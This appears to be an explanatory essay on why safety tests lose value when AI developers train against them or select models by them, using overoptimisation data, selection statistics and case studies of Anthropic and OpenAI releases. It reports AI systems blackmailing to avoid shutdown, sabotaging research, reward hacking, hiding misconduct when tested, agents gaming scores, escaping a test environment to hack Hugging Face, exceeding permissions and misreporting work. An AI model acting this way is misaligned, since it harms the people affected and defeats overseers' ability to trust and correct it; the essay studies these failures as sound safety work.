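With best-of-$n$, a developer who optimizes twice as far as the peak loses everything gained, and with reinforcement learning this happens at about 2.7 times the peak distance. An operator who watches only the proxy score gets no warning, because that score keeps rising. The researchers proposed the best-of-$n$ formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it still predicted the results well at 60,000.

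Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, had only the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers suspected this depends on the training settings. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-$n$ did for the same gain. But the two methods looked similar at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. These experiments don't show that training on an imperfect score is always worse than selecting by it.

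They also suggest a benefit from renewing the measure. If developers retrain the proxy on fresh judgements $k$ times along the way, and if the constants stay fixed and the distances add up, the gain becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

Each proxy then has to withstand only a short stretch of optimisation. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it does not reduce the part of the loss caused by plain noise in the proxy.

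Some newer methods train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that they over-optimise too. The reinforcement learning formula fits the paper's results when another model's judgements replace the gold score. A quadratic in $d$ fits about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact curve.

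The other change concerns data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. The reasoning resembles the earlier calculation about the best of 20 or 100 candidates. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so in their model the data can't identify anything better than the best of those, and the expected best of many draws from a bell curve rises very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 41%. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, more optimisation adds risk without adding to what is achievable. In their experiments, with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula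 explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

A few hundred failed checks are also a small sample of what an operator wants, so they probably justify only a modest amount of training. The comparison is loose, because the theory assumes the quality of each answer is independent of the rest, while one safety failure may teach a model something about others. All these experiments also treat the gold model as the truth. If people's ratings miss what matters, that adds a further gap, which none of these curves measure.

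### Training on near-copies of a safety test

Reward models mostly score answers to ordinary requests. The most direct evidence about safety tests comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic. The company had found that models from several developers, including its Claude models, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, with some blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

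The team generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios that each gave the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They kept transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them, and measured misconduct on three tests: blackmail, research sabotage, and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Approximate size | Average misconduct on the tests |
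|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, scaled up | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About the same as the row above |

The second row shows that misconduct fell by only a third, which is surprising because every transcript showed an assistant refusing almost the same temptation as in the tests. Training a model to pass a check it has failed is therefore not always easy, contrary to the assumption in the thought experiment about penalising failures. Misconduct fell much further once the responses explained why the assistant was refusing. The team got these responses by giving the model extra instructions while it wrote them, then removed the instructions before training.

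Training on the near-copies improved the model's test results but did not reduce misconduct on a held-out automated audit, which covered a broader range of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. The advice data, in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, looks quite unlike the tests. The model trained on it did better, with the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the audit.

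The two datasets differed in quality as well as in distance from the test. Claude had rewritten each advice response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, misconduct on the tests was 19%. A good score is more convincing when the training data is far from the test, but in this experiment much of the effect came from the content of the responses.

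Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also trained on near-copies of the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment because Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways.

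### Good behaviour in some contexts only

Kutasov and colleagues trace much of the original problem to a gap between chat and agentic work. Most of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chat conversations without tools, which had been enough for models that people mainly used for chat. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, describes a scaled-down run of safety-focused training on a smaller model, in which agentic misconduct fell only slightly and soon levelled off.

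MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar divide in 2025 in a model that had learned reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The habit had spread to other kinds of misconduct. After safety training on chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues from findings like these that good answers in a chat are generally weak evidence about a model that can act. An operator who promotes a chat assistant to an agent because it passed chat tests would be relying on that weak evidence.

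Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, produced the effect on purpose. They built on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also misbehaves in unrelated conversations. Developers can suppress this by mixing in harmless examples. The researchers asked whether doing so removes the bad behaviour or only hides it.

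In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.

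The experiment closest to a repair gave a milder result. The researchers first trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat behaviour. The model then appeared aligned on the standard questions. Under the code-like prompt, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times its rate without that prompt. The repair removed nearly all of the problem, even in the context that triggered it, but a check of 100 independent code-like prompts would miss what remained about two times in three.

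The source of the training data also matters. Some developers use inoculation prompting, which adds a line to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour expected, so that the model is less likely to learn to behave badly in general. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with wrong answers to trivia questions. When they later repeated the exact line, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if it had been trained on another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had been trained on its own. Training on its own answers is closer to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts, so these fine-tuning experiments may overstate the problem there.

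Training meant to fix a behaviour can make it worse. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned four models on examples of good behaviour and found more misalignment in the domain the examples covered. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, gave misaligned answers to 31.2% of privacy questions after training on examples of good privacy behaviour, compared with 13% after training on general safety examples. The increase was mostly confined to the domain of the training examples, so a general safety test might not reveal it.

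### Pressure on checks that were never in the training data

Keeping a check out of training helps avoid these problems, but it is not enough. The scenarios in the near-copy experiment were not the tests themselves, yet the scores on those tests still fell from 22% to 1%. How closely the training data resemble the check matters, and this is harder to verify than whether the data contain it.

Training on text about testing can also affect test results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes research in which developers fine-tuned models on synthetic documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks, without mentioning that they might be in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also reports this finding. A published description of a safety test could have the same effect once it enters the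 next model's training data. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose initial training had finished before Anthropic published the scenarios.

Even training unrelated to safety can change how a model responds to checks. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, models more often mention that they may be in a test as reinforcement learning proceeds. In 2025, researchers found a large increase in such mentions after training that focused on capabilities, included nothing to reduce scheming, and did not reward the models for recognising tests.

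It is less clear how much this awareness changes behaviour. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, found that a model took fewer covert actions when its reasoning mentioned an evaluation, so awareness of the test may explain part of the improvement they measured after training against scheming. Aranguri and Bloom found in 2026 that such awareness made one model refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. But when Knecht and colleagues inserted and removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open models, they found small effects at most. An operator can't assume that a model that mentions being tested would behave worse elsewhere, or that one that doesn't mention it would behave the same.

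Penalising visible misconduct has sometimes led to concealment instead of better conduct, a risk that Carlsmith raised in 2023.

### When training on checks makes a model safer

Developers have better ways to train a model than on near-copies of one test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that would fix ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). For each failure, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks. They knew which benchmarks would be used but never saw the test questions.

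For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed, then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. A method that closed 80% of the gap on three benchmarks and none on a fourth would have an arithmetic mean of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. This makes it hard to win by exploiting one test.

For all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark, but when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. This fits the toy model, in which adding cases without the test-like cue forces the model to rely on the danger itself. The jailbreak benchmarks, for example, disguised harmful requests in three different ways, so a habit tied to one disguise would not have been enough to do well on all of them.

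The best methods also outperformed the untrained model in almost all of the multi-turn audits, which were not used to choose them. This makes the study the best evidence here that training on checks can work, though only for failures that researchers already know how to measure. The agents tried to cheat in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs. In one form of cheating, they resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that noise would raise its score, which is another case of the retry problem. The researchers excluded the runs with cheating.

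Kutasov and colleagues also found that variety helped. When they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to chat-based safety training, the model's conduct in the agentic tests improved somewhat faster, even though the model never needed the tools.

The effects of safety training can also last through later training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents for safety and then for helpfulness, and the agents kept 84% of the safety gain. The researchers had expected the helpfulness training to undo most of that gain, because earlier work on chat models suggested it would.

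The timing of this training may matter too, because a weak model can't easily get around a check and its values are still forming. Similarly, a test of character that works on children can fail with adults. Suppose that, in the earlier thought experiment, early training raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 30% but cuts the check's likelihood ratio from 9 to 3. A model that passes then has about a 56% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% if the developer only discards models that fail.

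Nobody has measured those two effects together, so the figures only show that the trade can be worthwhile. There is some evidence that the effects of early training last. Before the usual fine-tuning, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and in related experiments the models that started out better aligned remained so through reinforcement learning. Anthropic also reports, in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), that a model generalises better from alignment training if it is first taught the content of its specification. Both projects taught principles early but did not train on checks, so they support only part of the argument.

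Carlsmith gives another reason for optimism. A model that isn't gaming its training has no reason to hide a bad goal, so ordinary tests should reveal it without testers having to trick the model. His example is a research assistant that has learned to follow its curiosity even when this means being dishonest. If testers give it a chance to satisfy its curiosity through dishonesty, it will do so, even if it knows this will lead to a low reward and a change to its goals.

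This should hold for most of the models in this section, provided the testers know where to look and ask many times. The model trained on poisonous fish recipes wasn't hiding anything, but it gave misaligned answers only to questions related to fish or the sea, and only a small share of the time. Carlsmith also notes that finding the bad goal leaves open what kind of model the next round of training will produce.

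## How developers choose which version to release

Developers can keep every safety check out of the training signal and still use the checks to shape the model. They have to decide which snapshot to keep, which training recipe to repeat, which failures to fix, which tests count and when to stop. If they look at check results before making these decisions, they select for passing the checks.

### Snapshots and recipes

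Developers save many snapshots of a model during training, and the last one is not always the best. Suppose a developer tests 20 snapshots on the same 50 scenarios, and each snapshot misbehaves in a different 5% of such scenarios. Any one snapshot has about an 8% chance of passing all 50, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 80%. If the developer releases a snapshot that passed, it will probably misbehave in about 5% of new scenarios, like the others.

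Running the test again may not reveal the problem, because the snapshot may behave well in these 50 scenarios every time and badly in others that the team could just as easily have written. Only new scenarios can show that it passed by luck. Snapshots from one training run usually resemble each other more than this example assumes, so the developer gets fewer independent chances at a lucky pass, but also has fewer real differences in safety to choose between.

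The choice of recipe affects the weights less directly. Let $\lambda$ stand for the recipe, including the mix of data and the importance given to each reward. Training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise a loss $L$, and the developer then picks the recipe whose model gets the best score $S$ on the checks:

$$\theta(\lambda)=\arg\min_{\theta}L(\theta,\lambda),\qquad \lambda^{*}=\arg\max_{\lambda}S(\theta(\lambda)).$$

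When a developer chooses a training recipe for its score on the safety checks, the score affects the released weights, even though it is not in the loss and does not influence any single training step. This selection is probably much weaker than training on the checks, because a team can try only a limited number of recipes, while training takes many small steps. It is also harder to detect, because an auditor who searched the training data for the checks would not find them.

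### Repairs and excused failures

Suppose a model has 100 flaws, the developer's tests can find 60 of them, and the developer repairs 50 of those 60. The model now has half as many flaws, but the tests can find only 10 of the remaining 50, so the share they can detect has fallen from 60% to 20%. The number of flaws the tests find has fallen by more than 80%, so anyone who judges the model by its test results will overestimate the improvement.

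Automated alignment research, in which AI agents look for ways to make AI systems safer, may face the same problem. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation will concentrate the agents' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

Developers also decide which failures can stop a release. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its launch-blocking safety evaluations mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. It used evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress, so a model that did badly on them could still be released.

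A team may also decide after a failure that the test was at fault. This is often reasonable, because tests contain errors, but people look harder for errors in a test that has just delayed their launch than in one their model passed. Suppose there are ten independent tests, and a safe model passes each with probability 95% and an unsafe one with probability 50%:

| Rule | Safe models that qualify | Unsafe models that qualify | Likelihood ratio |
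|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all ten tests | 60% | 0.1% | about 610 |
| Pass at least eight, with up to two failures excused | 99% | 5.5% | about 18 |

The second rule may well be better, since the first rejects two out of every five safe models. A problem arises when a team follows the second rule but reports its result as if it had followed the first.

Real tests are also less independent than these. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of a 2026 model, objects that the evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique concludes that some verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, but not that the model is unsafe.

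### Continuing until enough checks pass

A common way to end this process is to keep revising the model until it passes enough of the checks. This resembles the earlier case in which either every training idea works or none does. Suppose that a project is either sound, so that all its versions are safe, or flawed, so that every version has the same hidden problem. In each round of revision, a version passes with probability $a$ if the project is sound and $b$ if it is flawed. With $p$ for whichever probability applies, the chance that the first pass comes in round $k$ is

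$$p(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

These chances sum to 1 over all rounds for any $p$ above zero. A developer who never gives up will therefore eventually get a pass from either kind of project, and outsiders learn nothing from the pass alone about which kind it was.

They learn more if they know when it passed. The likelihood ratio for a first pass in round $k$ is

$$\frac{a}{b}\left(\frac{1-a}{1-b}\right)^{k-1}.$$

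Suppose strict checks pass a sound project only half the time and a flawed one a tenth of the time. The table compares an outsider who knows exactly which round the project passed in with one who knows only that it passed within a limit the developer had set.

| Round $k$ | Likelihood ratio if the first pass came in round $k$ | Likelihood ratio if the pass came somewhere in the first $k$ rounds |
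|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 1.5 |

A first pass in round 4 is slight evidence against the project, and one in round 10 is strong evidence. A limit on rounds, set in advance, preserves some of a pass's value as evidence even if the developer never publishes the number of rounds, because a flawed project can reach the limit without passing.

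The example assumes that revisions change whether a version passes but never whether it is safe. If a repair removes the cause of a failure, a late pass can be better evidence of safety than an early one. And if each round starts from an independent idea, as in the earlier thought experiment, the checks help pick out safer models. So the stopping rule is most dangerous when all the versions share a flaw that the revisions don't fix.

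### The dispute over Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a report on its pre-release tests, the *System Card* (2025), which included a detailed alignment assessment for the first time. A critic soon argued that the methods it described might not have prevented the release of a misaligned model.

As the critic read the card, Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots and used the results to guide training. This suggested an unstated rule of continuing until enough evaluations passed, then releasing the result. Such a process could produce a model that was deceiving its testers, but it could also produce one that behaved well only in the tested cases, or a "lucky roll", the first snapshot to pass this set of tests while other snapshots kept failing similar ones.

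The critic also pointed to the one outside assessment of scheming. Apollo Research tested an early snapshot and advised against deploying it because it schemed and deceived at high rates, but Apollo did not test the released model. Anthropic believed that a new assessment would have been more reassuring. The critic replied that a developer who revises a model until it looks safe will naturally believe this. Another reader noted in *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* that Anthropic had hired Apollo to reduce the risk of blind spots, and thought a second outside assessment would have added almost as much as the first. This reader considered it quite unlikely that the release would lead to a catastrophe.

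Several of the card's co-authors replied. One said the critic's description was accurate for some mundane behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, but not for most of the assessment. The team had mainly used adaptive tests, in which people and automated tools keep searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. The team had used these tests to find the model's tendency to take drastic action on its own initiative, and had never built a fixed test for it.

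The co-author also said the team had not iterated very hard against the assessment. When the team found that the model would resort to blackmail, it did not make a specific fix, because it did not understand the cause and thought training on similar scenarios would be too narrow.

Another co-author said the team's rule was to continue until it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was severe enough to justify delaying the launch. If the team had relied heavily on one evaluation in training, it gave more weight to others. It did not hold any evaluation back completely until the end. The co-author added that the team had also watched earlier snapshots and models, and that a deceptive model would very probably have slipped up at some point during development.

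The co-authors agreed that the assessment was not a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. One of them personally thought that a safety case for this model would rest mainly on claims that it lacked the capabilities to cause a catastrophe, even if it tried.

The critic is right that a developer who continues for long enough is guaranteed a passing release, and that Apollo's negative result belongs in the evidence about the final model, because that model came from the same development process. But the criticism does not show how much selection took place. A team that makes two light revisions after finding problems has applied much less selection than one that makes fifty, although both can end with a passing snapshot.

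The replies show that the simplest version of the criticism, that the team trained against a fixed list of tests until the model passed, is wrong about most of the assessment. They give less evidence that selection was weak, because nobody published a record of the snapshots, revisions and results, and memory is less reliable than such a record. For example, the co-author who described the work on drastic initiative first wrote that the team had not tried to reduce it, then corrected this to say that there had been some mitigation, probably with little effect.

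Discounting a test that has informed training is sensible, but the developer must still judge how large the discount should be. The rule about launch delays also leaves room for judgement, and it has the developer weigh the drawbacks of a delay when deciding whether the evidence is good enough. Watching earlier snapshots helps if problems appear repeatedly during training, but it helps less with a flaw that none of the tests can detect at any stage.

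Adaptive tests are harder to overfit than fixed ones because a model that has learned to handle one scenario soon meets another. But the co-author who stressed this conceded that the same problem recurs with the methods used to search for flaws. If a team revises its model until its best search methods find nothing, any remaining flaws will be ones those methods miss.

Anthropic called the assessment something other than a safety case, which answers the charge that it had claimed too much for it. The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited is also less exposed to this kind of selection, since developers rarely revise a model until it looks weak. But that argument weakens as models become more capable, and developers then have to rely more on alignment tests. The team's restraint over blackmail did not become a lasting rule. Kutasov and colleagues describe how Anthropic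 later trained two released models on near-copies of the blackmail test.

The critic asked for tests that the developer would run only on the final model, but recognized that if the model fails, the developer will presumably try to fix it, and the test will then start to guide development. The value of such a test therefore depends partly on what the developer does after a failure.

### A release that users liked

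In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI often tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates the result. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. Each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI initially thought that combining them may have made the model sycophantic, partly by weakening the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

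Changes that are harmless separately can easily cause harm together. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a candid answer on the main reward and three points higher on user approval. Training favours the candid answer as long as approval has less than a third of the main reward's weight. Two changes that each give approval an extra fifth of that weight would both look safe when tested alone. Together they would give it two fifths, and training would favour the flattering answer.

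Before launch, the offline evaluations generally looked good, as did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their responses with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no release test for it. It gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

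The A/B tests were also a poor independent check on this update. One of its changes added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and OpenAI also used those ratings as one of the measures in its A/B tests. If training makes a model better at earning approval, a test of approval will show an improvement whether the model has become more helpful or more flattering. Both training pressure and selection by people were present in this case, and OpenAI's account does not separate their effects.

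OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

The testers were right this time, but one case can't show how often such doubts are right. If experienced testers say every update feels slightly off, their doubts are little help in telling bad updates from good ones. A developer could check how reliable the doubts are by recording testers' impressions before each launch and comparing them with what happens afterwards. Without that record, the developer will be tempted to overrule the testers whenever the numbers are good, which is when testers are most likely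 to notice something the numbers don't show.

### Automated search for repairs

Developers can now hand much of the search for repairs to AI agents, which test far more candidates than people could. Chen and colleagues had agents look for training methods to fix ten alignment failures. For each failure, five agents sharing a leaderboard ran in parallel for up to 48 hours and together proposed between 44 and 221 methods. The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score.

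The winning score is inflated, as it is in any large field of candidates. By the earlier calculation, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average through noise alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their comparison with human researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which researchers submitted ideas, but it was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas in total and could not revise them after seeing results.

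The study's strength is that it kept some tests out of this search. The researchers first used the held-out benchmark only to confirm that the top methods had improved on the untrained models. They then used it to choose which top methods to test further, so the chosen methods' scores on it may be inflated.

The multi-turn audits served as the final test because they played no part in the choice. The researchers ran them with Petri, an automated tool that places a model in adversarial situations. The gains persisted when the researchers applied the methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger.

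Good benchmark scores did not always predict good audit results. In a further experiment, the researchers made the agents favour unusual methods. The new winners scored at least as well on the benchmarks as the earlier ones, but on the audit the winner for power seeking did much better and the winner for sycophancy did worse. A developer looking only at benchmark scores could not have known that one had improved on the audit and the other had got worse.

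In 26 of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating, the agents exploited noise in the scores by rerunning an unchanged model. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 cases reached the top three on its leaderboard, and that was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. No attempt to copy a benchmark's format or mislead the automated reviewer reached the top three.

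The researchers also tried the approach on a much more capable model, an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data to align the snapshot. After more than 50 attempts in about 60 hours, the best result closed 65% of the safety gap with only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released model.

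In this experiment, however, Claude Sonnet 5 was trying to raise a score from Petri, the same audit that had served as an independent test of the smaller models. A new kind of audit might therefore give a less favourable result. The researchers rejected methods that made the model more aware of being evaluated or more likely to refuse harmless requests, which ruled out two easy ways to improve the score.

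Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* examines three sets of runs at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, full of jargon, and researchers who read them often formed wrong impressions. The metrics also often did not capture the purpose of the task. A person who reviews only the winning method may therefore find it hard to tell what the search rewarded.

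### GPT-6.1 Astra

After a failure blocks a release, a developer may test later models for similar behaviour, as OpenAI did with its Astra models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for OpenAI's next flagship model, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

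That result did not carry over to every test of unauthorised action. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK AI Security Institute found that, in simulation, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on. The two results are consistent with a repair that dealt only with situations like the July incident. But GPT-6 Astra was also much better at hacking, so it may simply have succeeded at attacks that the older model could not manage.

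OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved it in late September after internal tests. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. It sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or misreported what it had done. This is good evidence that checks can stop a release even when a developer has strong commercial reasons to go ahead.

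The same model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means giving up before a task is complete. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. A developer who selects for persistence may get an agent that pushes through both technical obstacles and permission limits. If the developer then selects for staying within limits, the agent may start to give up too easily again. To do well on both, the agent has to distinguish technical obstacles from permission limits. It could learn to do this in general, or only for those that appear in the tests.

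OpenAI shelved that version but planned to investigate the cause of the regression and continue refining the underlying model, possibly for later versions of GPT-6, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. This makes sense, since some of the work behind a bad version can still be useful. OpenAI could also use the failed tests to guide its work on the next candidate.

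That candidate may be GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the interval as time to establish stronger safeguards. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems for part of the autumn, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", so the company still considers at least one form of deception worth reporting at release.

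The risks of a false pass have also grown. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first publicly released model to reach OpenAI's "High" level for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

If GPT-6.2 Astra was developed from the shelved GPT-6.1, a good result on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 failed could mean that OpenAI found and removed the cause of the failures. It could also mean that OpenAI tried several repairs and kept the one that scored best on those evaluations. An outsider would need to know how many versions OpenAI tested in those two months, and how the released version did on tests that OpenAI didn't use to choose it, to tell which explanation is more likely.

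## What reuse does to a safety test

Each time a developer acts on the result of a safety test, the next candidate depends a little more on the scenarios in that test, even if nobody trains on them. Suppose a team tries two versions of an agent's safety instructions, gets scores of 94% and 95%, and keeps the second. Part of that one-point gap may come from which scenarios the test happened to contain. After fifty such choices, the agent does better on these scenarios than on others the team could just as easily have written.

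### Why a test wears out

An extreme example shows how much someone can learn about a test's secret answers from scores alone. A filter has to label 4,000 requests as harmful or harmless, and the correct labels are secret. Someone submits 500 lists of random guesses and sees the score for each. The lists all score close to 50%, and the best gets about 52.4% by luck. This person then keeps the lists that scored above 50% and labels each request by a majority vote among them. The resulting list scores about 58%, though the same method would still be right only half the time on new requests.

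Blum and Hardt (2015) call this a boosting attack in *The Ladder*. Each list that scored above 50% agrees with the secret labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these advantages. Only the last list depended on any scores, and luck inflates its score more than three times as much as it inflates the best score among the first 500.

Adaptive data analysis is the study of questions that depend on the answers to earlier ones. Its basic result is that a fixed test can give reliable answers to many more questions when they are all chosen in advance than when they depend on earlier answers. Suppose a test has $n$ scenarios, drawn at random from all those that matter. If the developer chose a candidate before seeing any results, the chance that its score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$, by Hoeffding's inequality. With $k$ candidates, all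 chosen in advance, the chance that at least one score is off by that much is at most $k$ times that bound.

Now suppose the developer sees whether each candidate passed and picks the next one accordingly. One candidate comes first, either of two may come second, any of four may come third, and so on. The developer could therefore end up testing any of $2^k-1$ candidates. A guarantee has to cover all of them, because the results may steer the developer towards exactly those that the test misjudges. The two bounds are

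$$\underbrace{2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}}_{\text{chosen in advance}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{2(2^k-1)\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}}_{\text{chosen after earlier results}}.$$

The table shows how many scenarios these bounds require for 95% confidence that every score is within five percentage points of the truth.

| Candidates tested | Scenarios needed if chosen in advance | Scenarios needed if each choice depends on earlier results |
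|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | 738 |
| 10 | about 1,200 | about 2,100 |
| 100 | about 1,700 | about 14,600 |
| 1,000 | about 2,100 | about 139,000 |

Ten adaptive choices need about as large a test as a thousand choices made in advance. The last column gives the worst case, so a smaller test may well be enough. But its figures are for a developer who sees only passes and failures, and exact scores reveal more.

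Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) explain in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that when a test reports exact scores, the number of examples it needs can grow in proportion to the number of questions chosen using earlier answers. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the usual guarantee of a test's accuracy becomes useless once the number of models chosen this way reaches the number of test examples. A team reaches that point if it runs a 200-scenario test 200 times, adjusting its model each time.

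Dwork and colleagues also found a remedy, which is to add random noise to each answer. The answer's distribution then hardly changes if one scenario is replaced with another. Because the answers reveal little about any single scenario, a candidate designed from them can't fit the scenarios closely. With this noise, the number of scenarios the test needs grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions. The idea comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics about a group without exposing its members.

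### The reusable holdout

A year later, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, turned the idea into an algorithm called Thresholdout. It needs a training set, which the developer may use freely, and a hidden holdout set. For a safety test, these could be practice scenarios and hidden scenarios. The operator chooses a threshold, a noise level and a budget. For each candidate, the algorithm then works as follows:

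1. If the budget is zero, it gives no answer.
2. Otherwise it takes the difference between the candidate's practice score and hidden score, and compares that difference with the threshold plus some noise.
3. If the difference is smaller, it returns the practice score, so the developer learns only that the hidden score is close to it.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the hidden score plus some noise and reduces the budget by one.

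Here is a run with a threshold of four points and a budget of two:

| Candidate | Practice score | Hidden score | Threshold with noise | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 95% | 4.3 points | 96% | 2 |
| B | 99% | 91% | 3.6 points | 91.5% | 1 |
| C | 97% | 94% | 4.4 points | 97% | 1 |
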